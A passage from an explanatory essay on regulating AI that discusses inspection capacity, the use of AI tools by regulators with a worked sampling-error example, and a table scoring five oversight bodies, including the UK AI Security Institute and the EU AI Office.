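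The sceptics are largely right about detailed technical rules. Officials spent three years on one air pollution figure, about as long as the British institute has existed. The sceptics' argument is weaker against inspection. An inspector mainly has to find out whether a company's safeguards work and its claims are true, which takes much less knowledge than building the model. The law can also make the developer prove its case, as Hibbard suggested. Private evaluators would face the same difficulty, because they recruit from the same small group of experts and depend even more on companies for access.

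Regulators can also use AI. American federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of it in their inventory for 2025. Caputo thinks AI could sort public comments, explain technical records and identify the assumptions behind a decision, which would help an agency's critics as well as its staff. He would require agencies to record the testing and versions of every system they use, and to consult the public again if an update in effect changed a rule.

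The investigation at OpenAI suggests some caution about using AI for oversight. The researchers had so much material that they gave a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. A regulator might also have to rent its AI from a company it supervises.

People can check samples of the AI's work, but many mistakes could still go unnoticed. If they re-examine 300 records that it marked as harmless and find no mistakes, they can be 95 per cent confident that it is wrong about fewer than roughly 1 per cent of such records (3 ÷ 300). In a million such records, that could still mean almost 10,000 missed problems. AI can therefore help inspectors decide where to look first, but it cannot yet replace them.

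### Five bodies compared

The table scores five bodies from 0 (absent) to 2 (largely met). The scores are based on the technology each body oversaw and the powers it had, not on how well it used them. Adding up the scores would be misleading because the Atomic Energy Commission and the EU AI Office would both get 11 out of 16, even though the commission's duty to promote nuclear power undermined most of its strengths.

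| Condition | Atomic Energy Commission | Cambridge review board | Oakland privacy commission | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope test it can update | 2: could add new nuclear materials | 1: the council set its question and later widened the law | 1: broad definition, but only the council can change it | 2: no fixed threshold to outgrow | 2: the Commission can move the threshold and add models |
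| Access | 2: could inspect licensed reactors | 1: saw plans and questioned scientists, but could not compel them | 1: receives reports, but police withheld records | 1: early access, if developers agree | 2: can demand documents, models and source code |
| Incident reports and whistleblowers | 1: plants reported accidents, but whistleblowers lacked protection | 1: its rules made laboratories report unusual illnesses | 1: yearly reports, not prompt ones | 0: developers have no duty to report to it | 1: compulsory reports, but cover before release is in dispute |
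| Technical staff | 2: its own laboratories and expert advisers | 1: mostly laypeople, who could hire consultants | 1: skilled volunteers with no investigator | 2: more than 100 technical staff | 1: a mixed staff that can appoint outside experts |
| Independence | 0: had to promote the industry | 1: free of the universities, but one official chose the members | 1: separate from the police, but politicians appoint it | 1: public money, but under a minister | 1: public money, but it also promotes AI |
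| Power to stop | 2: could refuse or withdraw licences | 0: only the council could | 0: the council can overrule it | 0: can only advise | 2: can restrict or withdraw a model |
| Public reasons and appeal | 1: public hearings, but it hid research | 2: public debates, a report and a council vote | 2: public meetings and votes, and residents can sue | 1: publishes findings, but outsiders cannot challenge them formally | 1: companies can go to court, but it has not named those it questioned |
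| Reach across borders | 1: controlled exports, not foreign reactors | 0: covered one city | 0: covers one city's departments | 1: tests foreign models by agreement | 1: covers foreign models sold in Europe, but perhaps not unreleased ones |
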